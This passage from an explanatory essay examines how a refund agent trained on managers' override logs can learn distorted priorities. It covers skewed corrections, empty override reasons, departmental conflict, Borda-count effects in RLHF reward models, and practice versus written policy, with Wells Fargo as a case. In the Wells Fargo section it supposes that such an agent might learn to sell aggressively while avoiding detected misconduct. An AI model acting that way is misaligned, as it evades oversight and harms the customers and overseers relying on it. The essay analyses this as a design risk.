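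An analyst who wants to know what an organisation values is predicting its decisions, so the top row applies. Predicting outcomes instead wouldn't fix the problem, since the second row is also wrong. Rambachan and Roth also assume that outcomes are recorded accurately, which they wouldn't be if managers recorded fraud more readily against customers they disliked.

### What reviewers feel safe rejecting

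Many of the staff at St George's did not know what the program contained, and those who knew failed to report its bias. Collier (2020), in *A racist episode a necessary reminder*, writes that after he reported it, most of his colleagues ostracised him and he heard that he had forfeited any chance of becoming a professor.

Rejecting a refund proposal takes much less courage, but even a small deterrent will distort the log if it applies mainly to one kind of decision. Suppose the agent makes 100 offers in a month that are too low and 100 that are too high. Low offers bring angry calls, so managers correct 60 of them. Nobody complains about high offers, and cutting one may start an argument, so managers correct only 15. The log contains four times as many increases as cuts, although the agent's mistakes were evenly balanced. An agent that learned from this log would become too generous, and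 an analyst might report that the retailer values loyalty highly. A random audit would reveal the imbalance, provided the auditors don't have to deal with the customers.

Pay can have a similar effect. Singh and colleagues note that a doctor may have a financial reason to refer a heart failure patient to a cardiologist instead of starting the drug. Where insurers pay a fee for each service, the referral brings in billable visits and reduces the doctor's perceived liability. Where the contract rewards patients' outcomes, the financial reason disappears, so the same override suggests another reason, often a lack of confidence. The retailer should therefore keep a dated record of its bonus schemes alongside the log. If it tied bonuses to refund cost in July, a change in the weights that month may be due to the bonuses rather than to how managers see customers.

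Some rejections don't express a preference about the case. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026) describes a plant operator who gets a warning that a pump needs replacing. She ignores it, perhaps with a spare pump ready, to see whether the prediction comes true. An analyst who saw only the rejection might conclude that she values uptime over safety, when she is testing the system.

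### Reasons chosen for convenience

Asking reviewers for a reason should help to tell these motives apart. Hospitals have tried this on a large scale with prescribing software, which often requires doctors to give a reason when they override a safety alert.

*Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* (Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues, 2022) examined 4.4 million alerts at two hospitals in Riyadh. Doctors overrode 95% of them. For each override, they had to choose from a menu and could then type an explanation.

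| Reason selected | Share of overrides |
|---|---|
| Physician approved override | 43.4% |
| No overridden reason selected | 37.7% |
| Physician reviewed drug interaction | 7.8% |
| Physician clinical judgement | 5.5% |
| All others | 5.7% |

The two most common entries make up 81% of the total, and neither is a reason. Doctors typed an entry in fewer than 0.5% of cases, and 68% of those entries were nonsense, such as "CCCC" or "Gjgfh".

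An override with an empty reason can still be appropriate. Two pharmacists checked 307 of the overrides against patients' records and judged 79.5% appropriate. Their sample had similar numbers of most types of alert, while warnings about duplicate drugs accounted for nearly four-fifths of all overrides. Weighting each type by how often it occurred raises the figure to about 87%. But for alerts about a new drug allergy, only 16 of 37 overrides were appropriate. Because most overrides were appropriate overall, a system trained on all of them together might learn to hide allergy warnings too.

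Plausible reasons can also be hard to use. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, a study of drug-interaction alerts in primary care, the most common reason providers chose was "will monitor as recommended", which they gave for 43.9% of 496 overrides. This records an intention, and an analyst would need the patient's later records to find out whether anyone did the monitoring. Providers chose "other" 98 times but gave an explanation in only 18 of those cases. Reviewers judged 158 of the 496 overrides inappropriate.

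Even an acceptance may later be reversed. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* found that many physicians who had apparently accepted an alert later entered the same prescription again, so it counted an identical order for the same patient within 48 hours as an override. The retailer could similarly check whether a manager who accepted an £8 credit sent the customer a £12 voucher the next day.

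People who must choose a reason from a menu sometimes have to record a false one because the true one isn't listed. In July 2025, Massachusetts announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest Operations, a student loan company, according to DLA Piper's *State action targets use of biased AI underwriting models* (2025). In the *Assurance of Discontinuance*, the Massachusetts Attorney General alleges that when the true reason for declining an applicant wasn't on the menu, employees picked another that was. The Attorney General also alleges that until 2018 underwriters could overrule the company's model with no written policy on how to make exceptions and no practice for recording them, and that Earnest designed a later model at least partly to replicate earlier decisions. Earnest denies the allegations. If they are true, its log would have contained some false reasons for declined loans and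 no reliable record of the exceptions.

The retailer can test whether the order of reasons on its menu affects managers' choices by shuffling them. If managers choose "goodwill" for 40% of corrections when it comes first and 15% when it comes fourth, at least 25 points of the 40 are due to its position. The retailer can also check reasons against the facts. If half of the claims that managers rejected for "no photograph" have a photograph attached, the code is no guide to what would have changed their minds. Someone could also ask managers about a small random sample of decisions the same afternoon, while they still remember them. The settlement requires Earnest to let anyone in the company report concerns about algorithmic bias without repercussions, and the retailer could make a similar promise about corrections.

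### After the agent has learned from the log

D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, notes that the data for evaluating a new system come from the decision system people want to improve. Once the refund agent learns from its overrides, it becomes part of that system, and each new batch of records depends on what the agent learned from the previous one.

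A small imbalance in what managers correct can become permanent. Suppose a retailer's managers want to pay £20 for a certain kind of claim, and the agent offers £15 half the time and £25 the other half. Managers raise an offer to £20 if it is more than £3 too low, but let high offers through, so the average payment is £22.50. If the next version of the agent centres its offers on that figure with the same spread, it will offer £17.50 and £27.50, and managers will leave both alone. The override rate will fall from 50% to zero, so managers will appear to approve of the offers, although the retailer will be paying an average of £2.50 too much per claim.

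The meaning of an override also changes. Singh and colleagues expect that as a system gets better at common cases, the remaining overrides will concentrate on its blind spots, where the reviewer has information the system lacks. If managers at the refund desk override 20% of proposals in January and 5% in June, the January overrides may be about stingy credits and most of the June ones about broken parcels that the agent had no information about. The drop doesn't necessarily mean the managers have become more lenient. An analyst who fitted one rule to both months would mix a disagreement over money with a gap in the agent's data.

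A mistake can also disappear from the log, because nobody can override a proposal that the agent no longer makes. Singh and colleagues call this the no-self-correction problem. They imagine an organisation whose doctors habitually refer too few patients to cardiologists. The system learns from their overrides to suggest fewer referrals. Some patients who needed a referral get worse, but their records show only a general decline rather than a missed referral. The system looks successful by all the usual measures, because the override rate is low, the model of what is valuable is consistent with the doctors' decisions, and the estimates of their skill are stable. The retailer should therefore keep a list of what its agent has stopped proposing, as well as review what it still proposes.

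Managers may also behave differently once they know that the log trains the agent. For example, the agent might set a figure of £8 when a manager wants £20. If she has noticed that it moves only halfway towards whatever she enters, she can enter £32 to get £20 next time. An analyst would then overestimate what she wants by £12. Another manager might stop making exceptions through the system because she doesn't want a single act of kindness to become a policy. It isn't clear how often people do either, but both are sensible if the agent learns from every correction.

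Herrmann distinguishes an intervention, which changes what a system does for a limited time or in a particular case, from a permanent reconfiguration. The refund desk could make the same distinction by giving managers two buttons, "just this customer" and "customers like this", and training the agent only on decisions marked with the second. Managers would then have less reason to hide their exceptions.

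The retailer also needs some records that the agent hasn't influenced. It could send a random 3% of claims to managers with no proposal attached, never train the agent on the results, and tell managers so. If managers still pay £20 on those claims while the agent's approved offers average £22.50, the agent has drifted. If the average on those claims has risen too, the managers' own standards have changed, perhaps because they have got used to the agent's offers. At 1,000 claims a month, the sample is only 30 claims. If payments have a standard deviation of £6, one month's average is accurate to within about £2.10, which is barely enough to detect a £2.50 drift. Three months would narrow the margin to about £1.20, but only if the retailer doesn't change the agent in the meantime, so it should record the agent's version in every entry.

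## Conflicting signals from different departments

Even an unbiased log can contain conflicting decisions when departments have different priorities. A retailer's support managers deal with customers and want to keep them, while its finance department sees the monthly refund total and wants to reduce it. If support would pay a £300 claim that finance would refuse, the retailer may have no single priority for an analyst to find.

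### The firm as a coalition

Richard Cyert and James March thought it was normal for a company's departments to send conflicting signals. "People (i.e., individuals) have goals; collectivities of people do not," they wrote in *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963). Gibbons (2019), in *March-ing Towards Organizational Economics*, counts the book among the origins of the political view of organisations. On this view, a firm is a coalition of people who want different things and never fully reconcile them. It can still function because it attends to its goals in turn. A company under pressure both to keep production steady and to satisfy customers tends to do one for a while and then the other, so it seldom has to weigh the two goals against each other in a single decision.

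A retailer like this might tighten refunds after a month over budget and loosen them after a run of bad reviews. If the even-odds point is £20 in tight months and £60 in loose ones, an analyst who pools the whole year's decisions might report about £40, which no manager used. Adding last month's refund cost and complaints to the model would show whether the standard changes with them.

Members of a coalition also bargain with each other, and Cyert and March observed that they often do so by exchanging policy commitments. Finance might promise not to review refunds under £50 if support accepts a target for refund cost. If an analyst then used the £50 limit to estimate what a review costs, the estimate would reflect what the two departments negotiated.

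Departments may also slant the information they pass on, and Cyert and March expected recipients to allow for this. If support describes every claimant as furious and loyal, finance learns to discount the description. An agent that reads the same words in the log may believe them, so the analyst should prefer facts that come from neither department, such as the number of past orders.

### A voting cycle

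Disagreement needn't prevent a group from having consistent priorities, since it could put each question to a vote. But voting can produce an inconsistent result even when every voter is consistent. Three of the retailer's departments might rank the remedies for a broken coffee machine like this:

| Department | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support | Refund | Replacement | Repair |
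| Finance | Repair | Refund | Replacement |
| Warehouse | Replacement | Repair | Refund |

Support wants the quickest settlement. Finance wants the cheapest, and would rather refund the customer than send a second machine that might also break. The warehouse wants to clear its spare stock. When the three departments vote on each pair of options, a refund beats a replacement, a replacement beats a repair, and a repair beats a refund, each by two votes to one. The majority preferences therefore form a cycle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* credits the discovery of this paradox to the Marquis de Condorcet in 1785.

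If the retailer settled claims by votes between two remedies, no set of scores could reproduce its log, because the three remedies would beat each other in a cycle and each would need a higher score than the one it beats. If every pair came up equally often, a logit model would score all three the same and predict a coin toss, even though the same remedy won each time a given pair came up. If the winner of one vote then faced the third remedy, the third would always win. The analyst could then mistake the habits of whoever decides the order of the votes for the retailer's preference.

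A cleverer voting rule wouldn't remove the problem. *Social Choice Theory*, in the *Encyclopedia of Complexity and Systems Science*, summarises the economist Kenneth Arrow's theorem on this. With three or more options, no rule can turn every possible set of consistent rankings into a consistent group ranking while meeting three conditions: the group follows any unanimous preference, its ranking of two options depends only on how members rank those two, and no member always gets their way. A chief executive who settles every dispute can make the company's ranking consistent, but only by substituting her own ranking, which breaks the third condition.

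### How a group can still be an agent

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that a group can still be an agent with views of its own. *Groups with Minds of Their Own* (Pettit, 2003) describes a company owned by its employees, who must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy safety equipment. They agree that they should do so only if the danger is serious, the equipment works and they can bear the loss of pay.

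| Employee | Serious danger? | Effective equipment? | Bearable loss? | Forgo the rise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| B | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| C | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

A vote on whether to forgo the rise gives a unanimous no. But if the company votes on each of the three reasons and accepts the conclusion those votes imply, it forgoes the rise, which no employee supports. Pettit calls this the *discursive dilemma*. A group can follow its members' views on every question and risk contradicting itself, or it can stay consistent by sometimes overruling them.

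The dilemma also arises over time, even in groups that never discuss their reasons. Suppose the retailer's managers vote in March that the company is responsible for its courier's mistakes, and in May that it will compensate customers for anything it is responsible for. In July most of them vote against compensating customers for a parcel that the courier lost. The managers can accept the contradiction, pay the customer, or reverse one of the earlier rulings. Pettit argues that groups with a purpose tend to choose consistency, which he calls collectivising reason. A group that does so can hold a view that most of its members reject. He and List see this as a reason to treat the group as an agent whose views don't reduce to its members' views.

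*Accounting for groups* (Alexander and Morley, 2021) objects that the axioms behind the argument are neither natural descriptions of how groups judge nor standards that groups ought to meet. An analyst doesn't have to settle that dispute. It matters more whether the retailer's past rulings bind its managers. If a manager who voted against the March ruling follows it in July, the analyst can learn something from the rulings that a survey of managers' opinions would miss. If managers ignore the rulings, the retailer probably has several sets of priorities, and the analyst needs to know whose priorities apply to each claim.

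### A rate that neither department holds

Most analyses avoid the question by *pooling*, which means treating decisions by different people or departments as if one decision-maker had made them. Suppose support handles 800 large refunds and approves 90% of them, while finance handles 200 and approves 10%. Together they approve 740 of 1,000, so the pooled approval rate is 74%.

Neither department approves close to 74% of its cases, and the pooled rate depends on how the retailer divides the work between them. If finance handled 800 cases and support 200, the rate would be 26%, even though both departments made decisions the same way as before. An agent that copies the more common decision in the log would approve every large refund when the rate is 74% and refuse every one when it is 26%. *PEBS* (2026) describes the same fault in the training of language models, where pooling many people's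 ratings fits an average rater who doesn't correspond to any of them.

Pooling can also suggest a priority that doesn't exist. Suppose neither department cares how long someone has been a customer, but support handles 90% of claims from long-standing customers and finance handles 90% of claims from new ones. The pooled log will show approval rates of 82% for long-standing customers and 18% for new ones. An analyst who left the department out of the model would wrongly conclude that the retailer strongly favours loyal customers.

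### Hidden context and the Borda count

With more than two options, a pooled model does something less obvious than averaging. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) works out what such a model does in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way to train chatbots. People compare pairs of answers, a model learns a score that predicts their choices, and developers train the chatbot to produce high-scoring answers. The score usually comes from the same logit formula that an analyst would fit to the refund log.

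Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects people's choices but isn't among the model's inputs, such as who made the choice, what they were trying to achieve or what they knew. At the refund desk, the department is hidden context if it isn't one of the model's inputs. The researchers prove that a model trained this way ranks the options by their *Borda count*, named after a voting rule. An option's Borda count is the average probability that people prefer it to another option.

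Suppose that support makes 60% of the comparisons and finance 40%, and that every pair of options comes up equally often. Support prefers a full refund, then a half refund, then store credit. Finance prefers a half refund, then store credit, then a full refund.

| Option | Preferred to full refund | Preferred to half refund | Preferred to store credit | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full refund | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
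| Half refund | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Store credit | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The half refund gets the highest score, although most comparisons between the two favour a full refund. This happens because, at the best fit, each option's predicted average win rate equals its actual average win rate. An option's predicted average also rises with its score, so the scores must fall in the same order as the actual averages. Predictions for individual pairs can still be wrong. Here, the fitted model predicts that people choose a full refund over a half refund 42% of the time, but they actually do so 60% of the time. Comparing predictions with the log for each pair is therefore a simple way to find hidden context.

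The half refund may be a good compromise, since it is finance's first choice and support's second. But nobody at the retailer chose to settle disputes by Borda count, and under that rule a losing option can change which option wins. If store credit were not an option, the full refund would beat the half refund by 60% to 40%. Support could also get the full refund by falsely claiming to prefer store credit to a half refund, which would lower the half refund's count to 40% and let the full refund win with 60%.

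Comparisons also leave out how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college admissions chatbot used mostly by people from high-income families, who would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid scheme for poorer students. If 80% of users lose 1 unit of value from reading about it and the other 20% gain 20 units, mentioning the grant is worth 3.2 units on average, but the model learns to leave it out. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that when there is hidden context, no method can always recover the average value of each option from comparisons alone, however many there are.

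*Distributional Preference Learning: Understanding and Accounting for Hidden Context in RLHF* proposes training a model to learn a range of scores for each option instead of a single score. A wide range suggests that something missing from the model's inputs affects how people judge that option. The paper also uses *r²*, the share of the variation in scores that the model's inputs account for. In a test on a public dataset, some raters had judged which chatbot answer was more helpful and others which was less harmful, much as support and finance judge a refund by different standards. One version of the method gave an *r²* of 0.89 for the helpfulness ratings, 0.77 for the harmlessness ratings and 0.53 for the two together. The lower figure for the combined ratings revealed the conflict, although the model wasn't told that there were two sets of instructions.

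### What later research added

*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) finds a weakness in the version that produced those figures. Comparisons alone can't determine both the average score and its spread, so the method also needs rough absolute judgements, such as whether each answer meets a low standard and a high one. The other version that Siththaranjan and colleagues tested also showed a fall, from 0.63 and 0.53 to 0.41, so the conflict was probably real even if the exact figures are unreliable.

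*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys the research that followed. One problem it describes is that near-duplicate options can change the result. If support made 70% of the comparisons in the refund example, the full refund would win by 70% to 65%. But if the retailer then split store credit into a voucher and an almost identical gift card, the half refund would win by 77% to 70%. Researchers have proposed giving less weight to options that resemble each other, but someone still has to decide which options are similar enough to count.

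The Borda result also assumes that the model can give each option whatever score fits best. A weighted sum such as the refund desk's equation can't do this, because changing the weight on cost changes the score of every claim. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a model of this kind can rank one answer above another even when everyone prefers the other. When support and finance agree on something, an analyst should therefore check that the fitted rule matches it.

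*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a result by Xiao and colleagues that the training method does follow the majority if a single evaluator labels each comparison. Usually only one manager decides each refund claim. But different managers face the same choice between a full and a half refund across claims and departments, so the Borda result is probably still the better guide.

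The most useful finding for a firm may be that it helps to know which decisions came from the same person. With one comparison per person, an analyst can't tell an indifferent group from one split evenly between strong and opposite preferences. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per person can be enough to identify the different types of people, under fairly mild assumptions. The retailer already has hundreds of decisions from each manager, provided its log records who made them.

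### When departments only seem to disagree

The gap between support's 90% and finance's 10% may reflect a conflict of values, but there are at least three other possible explanations. Finance may get the suspicious claims, in which case the two departments could be applying the same standards. If support handled large refunds until June and finance has handled them since, the retailer may have changed its mind. Or the managers may be inconsistent, so that the gap depends on who happens to work in each department.

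People tend to underestimate the last of these. *Noise* (2021), by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, reports an audit at an insurance company in which underwriters priced identical policies. Insurance Thought Leadership's *Our Big Problem Noise* gives the date of the study as 2015 and the number of underwriters as 48. According to Conversable Economist's *Bias Has Been Overestimated at the Expense of Noise* (2019), the auditors compared pairs of underwriters by dividing the difference between their prices by the average of the two, so prices of £9,500 and £10,500 differ by 10%. Kahneman and his co-authors asked 828 executives in various industries how much they expected expert judgements to vary, and the median answer was 10%.

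strategy+business' *How noisy is your company* gives the actual median difference as 55%, which is the difference between £7,250 and £12,750. Among claims adjusters, whose work is closer to that of the refund desk, it was 43%. These people had the same job at the same company and were looking at the same cases, so neither a conflict between departments nor a division of labour can explain the gap. A retailer that compared one support manager with one finance manager could find a difference just as large and wrongly blame it on their departments. Having 200 finance decisions doesn't solve this if two people made them all.

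The retailer could run a similar audit by giving the same 20 claims to several managers in each department, without saying who else has seen them, and repeating some a month later. The table shows how much the managers' awards might differ, on average, under each explanation.

| Who sets the two sums | Departments conflict | Colleagues have different standards | Each manager is inconsistent | Labour is divided |
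|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same manager, a month apart | 10% | 10% | 40% | 10% |
| Two managers in one department | 15% | 45% | 42% | 15% |
| Managers in different departments | 60% | 47% | 43% | 16% |

The repeated claims let the analyst tell inconsistent managers from managers with different standards, which an ordinary log doesn't allow. They also address the concern in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) that some people give an answer without having any real preference. A manager who awards £10 one month and £40 the next for the same claim may not have a view for the analyst to combine with anyone else's. Managers might remember a distinctive claim, though, and repeat their answer to look consistent.

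An audit at a single point in time can't explain an old difference, so the retailer also needs dates. It can look for months when both departments handled large refunds, or for a manager who worked through the change. For agents that rely on stored information, *RegimeCouncil* (2026) also raises the question of whether a single entry is out of date or everything has shifted. A new courier might change only the rule on late parcels, whereas a new finance chief might change most of the rules.

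Some memory systems for agents make conflicts between departments harder to interpret by overwriting an old decision with the latest statement, even if that statement is only a proposal from another department. *Mem++* (Yehia, Abdelkareem and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that keeps every document with its date and author, and searches only those written on or before the date a question asks about. On 73 questions about the records of a fictional organisation, the system scored 57.6 out of 100 with one language model, compared with 36.9 for a system that overwrites. But ordinary document search scored 55.0, and did much better on questions about contradictions (75.4 against 47.2). None of the test documents named its author in the author field, so the result doesn't show how well the system uses information about who decided what.

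### Who gets to decide

If the audit shows a real conflict, the retailer has to choose how its agent will handle it. Each of the main methods includes an assumption about who is entitled to decide.

| Method | What the agent follows | Who it assumes is entitled to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Separate models by role | The priorities of the department that owns the claim | Whoever the retailer has put in charge of that kind of claim |
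| Latent groups | A vote among groups found in the data | Every reviewer or group, under a voting rule the designer picks |
| Weights by authority | An average that counts senior people more | Everyone, in proportion to rank |
| Decision Context's order | The asker's own rule, then the majority's, then none | Whoever is asking, then whoever corrects most |

Separate models suit a clear division of responsibility. If finance owns suspected fraud and support owns goodwill payments, the agent can apply each department's priorities to the claims that department owns. A small team may have made too few decisions for a reliable estimate. The classical remedy is *partial pooling*, which moves the team's estimate towards the average of the other teams. For instance, if a new team has approved all of its first five claims, the other teams average 60% and the analyst gives that average the weight of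 15 claims, the estimate for the new team is 70%. This makes sense for teams that do similar work, but pulling finance's 10% towards support's 90% would partly restore the pooling error. Separate models don't help with a claim that both departments think they own.

Department labels may not match the real division between managers. Perhaps managers who used to work in the shops are generous and those from the call centre are strict, whichever department they are in now. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) uses a method that finds such patterns by representing each person as a mixture of a few scores. One manager might be 80% "keep the customer" and 20% "save money", though the scores needn't have such clear meanings. Once the model has learned the scores from decisions it can match to individual people, it needs only a few comparisons to estimate a new manager's mixture. A separate voting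 rule then picks the winner.

That at least makes the choice of rule explicit. *Differential Voting* (2026) shows that changing the formula used in training can produce voting rules other than Borda's. In the cycle over the broken coffee machine, a rule called *maximal lotteries*, which Halpern and colleagues describe, would choose each remedy a third of the time. This treats the three departments equally, but a customer might object to being given a repair at random when her neighbour got a refund. No statistical method can establish that the warehouse should have a vote on refunds.

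Weighting decisions by authority doesn't answer that objection. If the retailer counts each finance decision four times, the pooled approval rate for large refunds becomes 50%, which still isn't either department's rate. Some kinds of authority also shouldn't be treated as weights. If a customer has a legal right to a refund, the lawyer who says so should prevail, however many people disagree.

A strict ranking avoids this, but someone has to define it. *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026) considers agents whose memory of a user's past actions conflicts with a developer's written procedure, and points out that no ranking between the two exists in advance. An agent that always follows the procedure can't adapt to legitimate exceptions, while one that always follows the memory may break compliance rules because the user once did. A firm that always ranked finance above support,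 or the reverse, would probably have similar trouble.

Decision Context, the system that compiles corrections into rules, settles conflicts in a fixed order. If the person asking has a rule of their own, the agent follows it. Otherwise it follows the rule supported by the most corrections, and if there is no majority, it abstains. Vahdat and Vaezipoor give the example of two people who want different measures of revenue. Following the asker is sensible there because each person can have the report they prefer.

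Refunds are different because the departments are spending the same money. Suppose support has made 40 corrections in favour of refunding late returns and finance has made 10 against. The agent would pay if a support manager asked and refuse if a finance manager did, so the customer's refund would depend on who opened the case. If someone from the warehouse asked, the agent would follow support because it had made more corrections, though that may be only because it handles four times as many claims. If the two sides were tied, the system would supply no rule, and the agent would presumably do what it would have done without the system, unless its designers had told it to ask someone.

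Vahdat and Vaezipoor's test doesn't show that this order helps, because an earlier version of the system got full marks without it on the scenarios named for conflicting users and for three users.

An agent also has to notice a conflict before it can abstain. *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer* (2026) tested agents with contradictory memories and found that a program that looked for opposing words detected only 18% of the conflicts. "Keep regular customers happy" and "hold refunds to budget" contain no opposing words, but they conflict over a £300 claim from a regular customer in an expensive month.

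The retailer could combine these methods if it first wrote down who owns which question. Finance might decide whether a claim looks fraudulent, support might decide goodwill payments up to £100, and the head of operations might settle any claim on which their rules conflict. The agent would use separate models for the questions with an owner and escalate the rest. The retailer could record each ruling by the head of operations and apply it as a precedent to later claims of the same kind.

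## Whether an agent should follow practice or policy

Even when its departments agree, a retailer's managers may all be doing something that its written policy forbids. Suppose the policy allows returns for 30 days, but over the past year managers paid for 140 of the 160 items that customers sent back between day 31 and day 40. An agent handling the next late return has to choose between the policy and the practice. The argument for following the practice is short:

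1. An organisation's past decisions show what it values.
2. An agent should serve what the organisation values.
3. So where the decisions and the policy differ, the agent should follow the decisions.

### The case for following practice

Nobody can write a policy that covers every case in advance. *Behavioural feasible set* (Park, 2026) draws on the economics of incomplete contracts, which holds that qualities such as prudence and fairness are hard to measure and therefore hard to write into an agreement. KPIs such as refund cost per order are incomplete in the same way.

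Managers' exceptions often repair such gaps. Suppose 110 of the 140 late returns were late because the retailer's courier missed the collection. Whoever set the 30-day limit probably wanted to stop people from using a coffee machine for two months and sending it back, so by making exceptions the managers served the limit's purpose better than its wording does. Employers rely on this kind of judgement so much that trade unions can put pressure on them through a work-to-rule, in which staff follow every written rule exactly.

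The retailer's leaders may also have accepted the practice. If the head of operations has seen a monthly count of late returns for three years and never objected, her silence is some evidence of consent. An agent that began enforcing the limit would change how the retailer treats its customers without anyone having decided to.

### Where the argument fails

The conclusion doesn't follow even if both premises are true, because a written policy is also evidence of what the organisation values. The argument also needs the premise that decisions are better evidence than the policy, which is true for only some gaps between practice and policy.

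"What the organisation values" is also ambiguous. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), the philosopher Iason Gabriel distinguishes several things an AI system could follow, including instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, interests and values. These can lead to different decisions about a return on day 34.

| What the agent follows | What it does with the return |
|---|---|
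| Instructions | Refuses it, because the limit is 30 days |
| Intentions | Pays, if the limit was meant only to stop long use |
| Revealed preferences | Pays, because managers usually do |
| Interests | Pays, if keeping the customer is worth more than the refund |
| Values | Pays, if refusing would be unfair because the courier caused the delay |

The argument for following practice treats revealed preferences as if they were values. In a firm, instructions and revealed preferences may also come from different people. The head of operations gave the instruction, but support managers revealed the preference through their decisions.

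The first premise fails when a shortage forced the decisions. At the American site, managers approve claims below $50 unread because a check costs about $4.50 of their time and saves about 9% of the claim. If an agent can check a claim for 10 cents, checking pays for itself on any claim above about $1.10. The reason for the $50 threshold doesn't apply to such an agent, so it should copy the managers' willingness to trade money for time, but use its own costs.

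Following practice also fails when the organisation regrets what it did. Suppose a manager pays £300 to a customer who threatens to post an angry video, and the head of operations then tells the team never to do that again. An agent that learns from the log will find the payment there but may miss the instruction, which may be recorded only in an email.

The second premise needs a limit, because organisations can value things they have no right to pursue. If managers routinely refuse refunds that the law guarantees, or treat one ethnic group worse, as the selectors at St George's did, an agent shouldn't copy them even if the chief executive approves.

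A common practice may also be unauthorised. A support manager with a £100 limit who pays £150 in two instalments of £75 is breaking a rule, and doing it 50 times doesn't give her the authority. An exception is a better precedent if the person who made it was entitled to, recorded it openly and gave a reason that would also apply to the next customer. An agent can't tell such an exception from a breach if the log records only amounts.

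### How deviations become normal

People can also stop noticing that they are departing from a rule. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the *normalisation of deviance* in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of the 1986 space shuttle disaster. Rubber rings sealed the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets. On earlier flights, hot gas had damaged these rings, which the design didn't allow for. Each time, engineers analysed the damage, judged the risk acceptable and treated that level of damage as normal from then on. In Vaughan's account, they were mostly following NASA's procedures rather than knowingly breaking them.

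The shuttle had returned safely from all 24 earlier flights, but that was weaker evidence of safety than it seemed. Even if the flights had all been alike, 24 successes would be consistent with a chance of disaster as high as 12% per flight, by the formula Li and Zhao use for uneventful cases.

Something similar could happen on a smaller scale at the refund desk. Managers might stop asking for photographs on claims below £20, see no rise in fraud, and raise the limit to £50 and then £100. An agent that learned from the latest year of decisions would treat £100 as the starting point. Approval from above isn't a complete safeguard either, since NASA's formal reviews had accepted the damage. A reviewer who compares each step only with the previous one can approve a long series of small departures without considering their total.

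### What an agent would have learned at Wells Fargo

The American bank Wells Fargo is a hard case for the view that an agent should follow practice, because its managers rewarded the same behaviour for more than a decade. In February 2020 the bank agreed to pay $3 billion to resolve criminal and civil investigations, according to the FDIC Office of Inspector General's *Wells Fargo Agrees to Pay $3 Billion* (2020). The bank's admissions are in the US Department of Justice's *Wells Fargo Deferred Prosecution Agreement*.

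The bank told investors that its selling was "needs-based". Its 2012 statement of values said that it started with what the customer needed, "not with what we want to sell them". But the Community Bank, the division that ran the branches, set sales plans that didn't fit this policy. By about 2010, many of the division's employees thought the plans were far too high to meet by selling products that customers wanted. Thousands of employees responded by committing fraud or selling accounts that they believed customers didn't need. Some opened accounts without permission and moved customers' money into them so that the accounts would count as sales.

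Wells Fargo's *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017), by the bank's independent directors, describes what managers rewarded. Regular reports ranked districts by sales, and promotions often went to the best sellers. Leaders expected only half the regions to meet their targets. The head of the Arizona region told a subordinate to keep the share of new accounts with money in them above 87.5%, and mentioned the "opportunity costs" of reaching 100%. She was in effect accepting that up to one new account in eight would be empty so that the bank could make more sales.

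The directors had a reason to blame managers rather than themselves, and the division's head declined to be interviewed. But the directors also criticised the board, and the bank's later admissions support their main findings.

Nobody trained an agent on these records, but it is possible to work out roughly what one would have learned.

| Record | What it contained | Likely lesson for an agent |
|---|---|---|
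| Rankings and promotions | High sellers did best | Open as many accounts as possible |
| Guideline on empty accounts | Up to 12.5% was acceptable | Don't lose a sale to avoid an unused account |
| Dismissals | About 5,300 people lost their jobs over sales practices | Avoid misconduct that investigators detect |
| Customers' contact details | Staff had entered false ones, sometimes to keep surveys from reaching customers | Few customers object |

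The dismissals signalled disapproval of fraud, but the bank kept the targets that encouraged it. An agent that learned from the first and third rows together might have tried to sell as much as it could without getting caught.

The practice also changed when sales pressure changed. The share of new accounts with money in them fell from about 90% in 2005 to below 80% in 2012. It rose above 95% by 2016, after the bank slowed the growth of its sales goals and began monitoring sales practices more closely. An agent trained in 2012 would have learned how employees behaved under the earlier goals and treated that behaviour as what the bank wanted.

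Following policy would have helped only if the agent had chosen the right document. The sales plans were official too, and they conflicted with the statement of values. An agent told to obey both would have needed someone to decide which took priority.

Reporting the conflict could also have failed. Internal investigators and others had been warning the division's leaders since the early 2000s, and in 2004 one investigator wrote of a "growing plague". But those leaders were responsible for the sales goals. According to the directors, the division's head and her risk officer impeded attempts to escalate the matter, and the board learned only from the September 2016 settlements how many employees had been dismissed. That month, the bank announced it would abolish the goals.

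### Follow, refuse or report

An agent that finds a gap between practice and policy can follow either or report the gap to someone with authority to settle it.

| What the agent does | When it works well | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Follows practice | People with authority know about the exceptions and accept them | Repeats breaches and outdated habits on every case |
| Follows policy | The rule protects someone's safety or legal rights | Brings back the mistakes that exceptions were repairing |
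| Reports the gap | The same gap affects many cases | Takes up senior people's time and delays an answer |

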